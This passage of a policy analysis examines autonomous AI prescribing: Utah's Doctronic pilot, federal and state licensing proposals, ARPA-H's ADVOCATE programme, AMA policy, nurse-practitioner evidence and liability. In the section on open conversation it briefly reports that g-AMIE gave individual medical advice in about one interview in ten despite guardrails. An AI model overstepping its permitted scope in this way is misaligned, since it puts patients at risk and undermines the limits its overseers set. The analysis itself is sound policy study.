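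The trial didn't compare the application's decisions with a clinician's for the 10,332 people the application turned away, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how many of them should have had a statin. AstraZeneca's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)* lists a single treatment group, so it didn't compare participants with patients who got statins from a doctor. Nearly all participants read above an eighth-grade level, and the application was only in English, so people who struggle with the questions might do worse. AstraZeneca, which sells rosuvastatin as Crestor, funded the trial.

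### What made these arrangements acceptable

| Arrangement | Task | Limit on the action | How an error comes to light | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Keep glucose in range | Limits in the software and the patient's settings | Glucose readings every few minutes | Manufacturer, or clinician for the settings |
| LumineticsCore | Detect one eye disease | Refer or rescreen | Specialist examination or later screening | Manufacturer, by contract |
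| Pharmacist's emergency refill | Continue an existing drug | Usually a month or less | Prescriber or patient notices | Pharmacist |
| Refill protocol or standing order | Apply written criteria | Listed drugs and doses | Check of the file | Physician who approved the rule, and staff who follow it |
| Nonprescription drug with a screening step | Decide whether one drug suits the buyer | One drug and dose | Failure reports and repeat screens | Drug company |

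In all five, the task is narrow, the action is limited, and someone has accepted or been given responsibility. They differ most in how quickly an error is found. The pump can respond within minutes, but eye disease missed at one screening may not be found until the next, a year later. A large trial of LumineticsCore against an expert standard compensates for that delay. Pharmacists' refills have neither rapid measurement nor a comparable trial, and depend more on the pharmacist's judgment and the short duration of the supply.

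### Whether a language model in open conversation qualifies

The action is the easiest part to limit, because ordinary code can enforce Doctronic's formulary and dose limits whatever the language model writes. In this respect the service is about as restricted as a refill protocol, but a permitted renewal can still cause serious harm if the patient is bleeding or pregnant.

A chatbot is much harder to keep to a narrow task than a retinal camera, because a patient can ask it about chest pain and it has to recognize that the conversation has moved outside its task. Two patients in the Boston trial of AMIE raised problems that the researchers had tried to exclude, and g-AMIE gave individual advice in about one interview in ten despite its guardrails.

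Measuring the outcome is also difficult. After a lisinopril renewal, the patient's blood pressure may drift for months without anyone noticing. A service could get feedback closer to that of the insulin pump by asking her to measure her blood pressure at home before the renewal and again two weeks later. Those readings would show whether her blood pressure is poorly controlled or too low, but detecting a failing kidney would require a blood test.

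Testing a conversation in advance is harder than testing a questionnaire, because patients can describe the same symptom in many ways. A chatbot may also respond differently to the same words on different days, and the company may replace the underlying model at any time. By contrast, Abràmoff and colleagues tested a version of the eye-screening software that the company had locked before the trial, and under the FDA's rule, a drug company must keep to the screening step the agency approved.

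Open conversation has an advantage over a fixed form. A patient who doesn't think of greying vision as dizziness may tick "no" on a questionnaire but mention it when a chatbot asks how she has been feeling. A service could use the chatbot to collect such details and let fixed rules make the decision, sending the case to a clinician if a test result is missing or there is a possible warning sign. The company could test those rules completely, but it would still have to show that the chatbot passes on what patients tell it.

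Contracts and law mostly determine who is responsible. A chatbot company could accept liability for its decisions, as Digital Diagnostics has, but Doctronic's terms tried to exclude it. The evidence required also differs. Doctronic, whose formulary includes statins, could launch after a study of urgent-care visits, while a company that wants to sell a statin through a fixed web questionnaire must first show the FDA that the questionnaire works for that drug.

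## Proposals to relax the requirement and their likely effects

Utah's agreements are temporary and apply only in that state. A company that wants its software to prescribe permanently, or nationally, needs a change in federal law, a new kind of licence or similar permission from other states. Legislators, academics and lobbyists have drafted proposals for each, and a federal agency is paying for software that might operate under them.

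### The Healthy Technology Act

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would add AI to the practitioners who may authorize a prescription under 21 U.S.C. § 353(b). Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), the software would qualify only if a state statute authorizes it to prescribe "the drug involved" and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it through one of the agency's device pathways.

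The bill would require more of Doctronic than Utah does now. The state legislature would have to pass a law allowing software to prescribe lisinopril. The existing agreement probably wouldn't count, because a state office signed it and it only suspends enforcement. Doctronic would also need the FDA's permission. According to *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), the agency had not authorized any generative AI model by April 2026.

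The bill doesn't explicitly require the FDA to have authorized the software specifically to prescribe, so a company might argue that clearance for a narrower task was enough. It also accepts emergency authorization, which requires weaker evidence. The bill has no rules on human review, record-keeping or insurance, and it doesn't amend the separate law on controlled substances.

H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), was introduced on January 7, 2025, and was still in committee as of April 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

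### Licensing software like a clinician

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), by Eric Bressman and three co-authors, proposes licensing language models much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They think the FDA's device rules suit software with one narrow task, such as flagging a suspicious spot on a lung scan, but a language model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel a patient.

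Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out steps for licensing the software. The software would first take a national test of particular skills, then go through a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much supervision. Each hospital could set tighter limits, and a board could put the software on probation or revoke its licence. The software would be retested every year with updated tests.

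Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers, whose certification would bind the states. The software would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a licence for a rural clinic under which the AI might take histories and recommend next steps but still need a clinician's sign-off to prescribe.

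The two groups disagree about exams. Bressman wrote in April that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can do well on test questions and still invent facts or give in to a patient who pushes for a particular answer. He is probably right, so most of the evidence that a model is safe would have to come from the supervised period. But Utah's pilots show that a few hundred supervised cases can't rule out rare, serious harm.

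In an editorial on the first proposal, Rittenberg (2025) wrote that it left several critical details unresolved. An obvious one is whether the licence stays valid when the company replaces the tested model. Neither proposal is law, and both depend on new federal powers.

### Waivers and model laws in other states

Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona and that Texas and Wyoming have regulatory relief programmes similar to Utah's. These programmes could make pilots easier to arrange, but each state would still have to approve its own.

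Some groups want permanent laws instead. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would license companies to provide care through AI, including software that prescribes without anyone supervising each case. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and both failed, according to *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a post on Nonalgorithmic, a physician's blog. Under the September version, a company would start with a two-year provisional licence. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get that licence based on its own sworn statement.

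The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, has posted a closely related draft. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would create a nine-member advisory board, with four members licensed to provide health care. Any new rule that materially restricted these companies would need two-thirds of the votes, so any four members could block it. The regulator would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. These requirements would make it hard to respond to early warnings, because the evidence at that stage is usually incomplete.

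The draft describes clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". A state can say this in its own law but can't remove the FDA's authority over software that meets the federal definition of a device. With some exceptions, the draft would also make the regulator license any company that already has unrestricted permission in another state, so a lenient state's decision could spread to other states. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if ALEC's board approves it.

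Other states are tightening their rules. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Holland & Knight, and California's AB 1979 bars AI in clinics from performing licensed functions on its own.

### ADVOCATE, a federal programme for heart care

In January 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, announced ADVOCATE, a programme to produce AI agents that could get FDA authorization. The agents would help patients book appointments, advise on diet and exercise, and write and change prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). The programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, said in TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* that the aim was software that could do "everything a clinician can do over the phone".

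In September ARPA-H chose six teams, with total funding of $62 million (Hughes, 2026, *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*). TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* describes their tasks. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build the agents and must submit them to the FDA within 24 months. Stanford University will build a second AI system to look for unsafe recommendations. Duke University will arrange testing across five health systems. Kaiser Permanente will try the agents in its hospitals and clinics, first in "shadow mode", where the software makes recommendations that don't affect care, and then in randomized trials.

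Atman Health (2026) is starting with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Patients need four kinds of medicine, and clinicians raise the doses over several months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. The company's language model talks to the patient and reads the records, but a separate program with more than 9,000 fixed criteria makes the clinical decisions. That program can still be wrong if the language model gives it incorrect facts.

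ADVOCATE's tasks are riskier than Doctronic's because its agents would change doses, but its plan for gathering evidence is much better. Its randomized trials could show whether patients stay out of hospital, which nobody has yet measured in Utah. No ADVOCATE agent has FDA authorization, and the submissions aren't due until about September 2028.

### The American Medical Association's objection

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in November 2026 that it announced under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". In its press release, the AMA said it was drawing a clear line between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine.

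The AMA's older policies explain much of its reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a proposed resolution against AI prescribing and licensure, reprints them. The policies call for a "qualified human" in most medical decisions, defined as a physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Under these policies, the physician should step in earlier when the possible harm is greater, and AI should strengthen the patient-physician relationship instead of replacing it. In June the AMA added that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

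An AMA framework published in October is more flexible. Its starting principle, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". The framework uses the word "licensure", but Nonalgorithmic points out that a footnote defines this as permission for an AI system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and excludes a licence to practise medicine. The AMA seems willing to give software some clinical authority if the evidence supports it, but not to treat it as a doctor. This is fairly close to the position of Bressman, who would license software for listed functions, and much further from Cicero's, which would make the company a health care provider in its own right.

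The association has a professional interest in the outcome, and some of its opponents have a financial one. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes an article in the medical journal JAMA predicting that "AI-alone medical care is likely to be better" than care by physicians with or without AI. Its authors include Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai, and the investor Vinod Khosla. Some trials comparing doctors with AI support the prediction on written cases, but the prediction covers whole areas of practice.

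### The nearest precedent: nurse practitioners

Nobody has yet measured the wider effects of letting AI prescribe alone. Many American states have set the nearest precedent by letting nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate clinical training, prescribe without a physician's supervision. States changed their laws in different years, so researchers can compare health care before and after each change, using other states as a control.

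Evidence on the quality of care is mixed. Mundinger, Kane and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or physicians with the same authority, and found that the patients' health was similar after six months (*Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*, 2000). Chan and Chen used near-random variation in who treated each patient at 44 Veterans Health Administration emergency departments (*The Productivity of Professions*, 2022). Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer, cost 7% more to treat and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days than physicians' patients. Independence may therefore work well for routine care but less well when the patient could have almost anything, which is an argument for starting AI with prescription renewals.

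Unlike software, nurse practitioners can examine the patient, and they had usually prescribed under supervision for years before the law changed. The studies are therefore more useful for predicting how patients and prices respond to a new prescriber than how safe a chatbot will be.

### Access and waiting time

Supporters expect the main benefit to be better access to care. Bergman argues that AI that assists clinicians can only stretch the existing workforce, while AI that acts alone adds capacity. Atman Health cites a finding that 1,454 of 3,143 American counties have no practising cardiologist.

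The nurse practitioner laws improved access. *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2019) compared states from 1990 to 2014 and found that independent prescribing was associated with better self-reported mental health and fewer suicides. The gains were largest where patients had little access to psychiatrists and among groups that physicians had underserved. *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) found more routine check-ups and fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can manage.

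A renewal service would probably have a smaller effect. Someone with untreated depression needs a diagnosis and a first prescription, which Doctronic can't provide. Nolla's acne software and the ADVOCATE agents come closer to adding a new clinician. The only sign of demand so far is Pavelle's statement that repeat use is "off the charts", and his company hasn't published waiting times.

### Price and the number of prescriptions

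A renewal in Utah costs only $4, but that fee may depend on dropping sign-off. Suppose a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each case (both figures are invented). Reviewing all 1,000 requests would cost $5,000, more than the $4,000 in fees. Under the third phase's rules, physicians would review only the escalated cases and a 10% sample of the rest, or about 352 cases, for $1,760. That saving would give a company a reason to want to reach the third phase.

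Nurse practitioner laws had a modest effect on prices. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to find that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3–16%. Software could cut prices further, because serving another patient costs its owner very little. Spending on medicines could still rise if more people renew their prescriptions.

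The number of prescriptions will almost certainly increase, which is partly the aim. Whether the extra prescriptions help depends on the drug. *Opioid Prescribing by Primary Care Providers* (Lozada et al., 2020) examined more than 220,000 clinicians who treated Medicare patients in 2015. By its definition, 8.0% of nurse practitioners and 3.8% of physicians overprescribed opioids. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were more than 20 times as likely to overprescribe in states where they could prescribe independently as in states that restricted them. This supports keeping controlled substances off the formulary, but it doesn't prove that independence made these clinicians careless, because the data cover only one year and the restricted states already limited what they could prescribe.

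### Missed reassessment of long-term treatment

Stanford Law School warns that automated prescription renewals could remove a prompt for patients to have check-ups. This is a projection, since nobody has reported whether Doctronic's patients see a doctor less often.

The nurse practitioner studies are of little use for predicting how software would affect check-ups. Check-ups became more common in those studies, but a nurse practitioner who renews lisinopril can take the patient's blood pressure at the same visit. A chatbot that renews the tablets gives the patient one less reason to book a visit, so it could well make check-ups less common.

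Utah's limit on renewals without a visit should help if patients can get an appointment. The state could measure missed monitoring directly by comparing the share of Doctronic's patients who had a blood pressure reading and a kidney test in the past year with the share among similar people who renew through a clinic.

### Clinicians' workload and income

Utah's third phase would save physicians time, but nobody knows what effect that would have. They might see patients with harder problems, or their employers might hire fewer physicians.

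Kleiner and colleagues found that physicians earned more and worked longer hours in states that let only physicians prescribe controlled substances, while nurse practitioners earned less and worked fewer hours. The restriction evidently shifted some of the work from nurse practitioners to physicians. If software took on some of this work, some of the income would go to a company instead.

A study of about $45 billion in Medicare payments from 2023 gives an idea of which doctors could lose income to AI. According to a newspaper report on the study, Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل ينجو الجَراح من الذكاء الاصطناعي بينما يواجه طبيب الأشعة خطر الاستبدال؟*, assessing patients and managing their treatment accounted for 87% of payments to family doctors, while physical procedures accounted for 68% of payments to dermatologists. Software could take over part of a family doctor's consultation, but it can't remove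 a mole. The study measured which services need a physical presence and didn't test whether AI could perform the others safely.

### Who pays for harm

The proposals assign responsibility differently.

| Proposal | Who would pay if a prescription harmed a patient |
|---|---|
| H.R. 238 | Doesn't specify |
| Bressman and co-authors | Clinician and institution for supervised or riskier work, developer as autonomy increases |
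| Cicero's model act | The licensed company, with a cap on some damages during the provisional stage |
| AMA policy, November 2026 | Vendor, manufacturer or distributor of a defective product |

The cap in Cicero's act applies to non-economic damages, which compensate for harms such as pain and lost independence. A retired woman who has a stroke has no wages to lose, so non-economic damages could make up much of her claim. The act also protects the company's medical director from automatic liability for the software's decisions. Patients would therefore get less protection during the provisional stage, when there is the least evidence about the software.

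Patients may struggle to benefit from the AMA's seemingly more generous rule because it covers a "defective" product, and they have often failed to show which defect caused their injury. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would also protect physicians who decline to use AI or follow its advice. An older AMA policy would help patients more reliably by requiring developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures and carry insurance.

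Kleiner and colleagues found no evidence that looser rules for nurse practitioners changed malpractice premiums. This is mildly reassuring about harm, but insurers already knew how to price a nurse practitioner's mistakes, whereas they have almost no claims history for software that prescribes.

### One error repeated across many patients

Clinicians differ in skill and in the mistakes they make. In Chan and Chen's study, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time, even though physicians did better on average. A state that licenses one AI system, by contrast, gets the same strengths and faults in every case.

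Suppose an AI service renews lisinopril for 100,000 people a week, and an update makes it stop asking about potassium supplements, which can be dangerous with the drug. If 1% of those people take them, the service puts 1,000 patients at risk in the first week. A nurse practitioner who forgot the same question and renewed lisinopril for 20 people a week would put one patient at risk about every five weeks. Physicians who review a sample of the service's renewals might not catch the mistake, because the files wouldn't mention potassium if the service never asked about it.

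Once someone finds the fault, the company can correct it everywhere at once and use its logs to contact everyone affected, which would be nearly impossible with 1,000 separate clinicians. The main task is therefore to find faults quickly. Annual tests, as in Bressman's proposal, would be too slow for the fault in this example. Stanford's monitoring system for ADVOCATE could be faster, provided it doesn't miss the same errors as the prescribing software. A company could also release each update to a few hundred patients first and have physicians interview some of them separately.

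### The claim of 125,000 deaths a year

Supporters of easier renewals often begin with the harm caused when patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that this non-adherence causes "125,000 preventable deaths" a year in the United States.

The figure is poorly sourced. Many articles credit it to Viswanathan and colleagues' *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Self-administered Medications for Chronic Diseases in the United States* (2012), which reviewed ways to improve adherence and didn't count deaths. Others cite *The Price You Pay for the Drug Not Taken* (1998), a business magazine article. The number seems to go back to the 1980s, when it referred to heart medicines alone. It has hardly changed since, although the population and the available drugs have, so people have probably copied it rather than recalculated it.

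It is also hard to estimate how many deaths missed medicine causes. *A Meta-analysis of the Association Between Adherence to Drug Therapy and Mortality* (Simpson et al., 2006) found that people who took a placebo reliably had about 44% lower odds of dying than people who took it unreliably. The placebo can't have caused that difference, but people who take their tablets regularly tend to be healthier or more careful in other ways. A simple comparison therefore exaggerates the number of deaths caused by missed medicine.

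Even if the figure of 125,000 deaths were right, easier renewals could prevent only some of them. Many people stop taking their medicine because of side effects, forget their tablets or decide they don't need them. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction", which would be 37,500 deaths, but his examples of friction include being unable to afford the medicine as well as running out of refills. Nobody has published what share of the friction comes from missing refills, or how many of those patients an AI service could help. If we assume a third and a half, purely for illustration, the service could prevent 6,250 deaths, or 5% of the original figure. Doctronic's formulary also excludes injectables, including insulin, one of the most dangerous medicines to run out of.

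Removing a barrier to getting a drug doesn't guarantee that patients take it. *Full Coverage for Preventive Medications after Myocardial Infarction* (Choudhry et al., 2011) reports a trial of 5,855 heart attack patients, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive free medicines. Adherence rose by only 4 to 6 percentage points, and there was no clear reduction in the main outcome, a first major vascular event or a procedure to restore blood flow. For most patients, renewing a prescription is a smaller barrier than cost, so a renewal service is likely to have a modest effect on deaths, which would take a very large study to detect.
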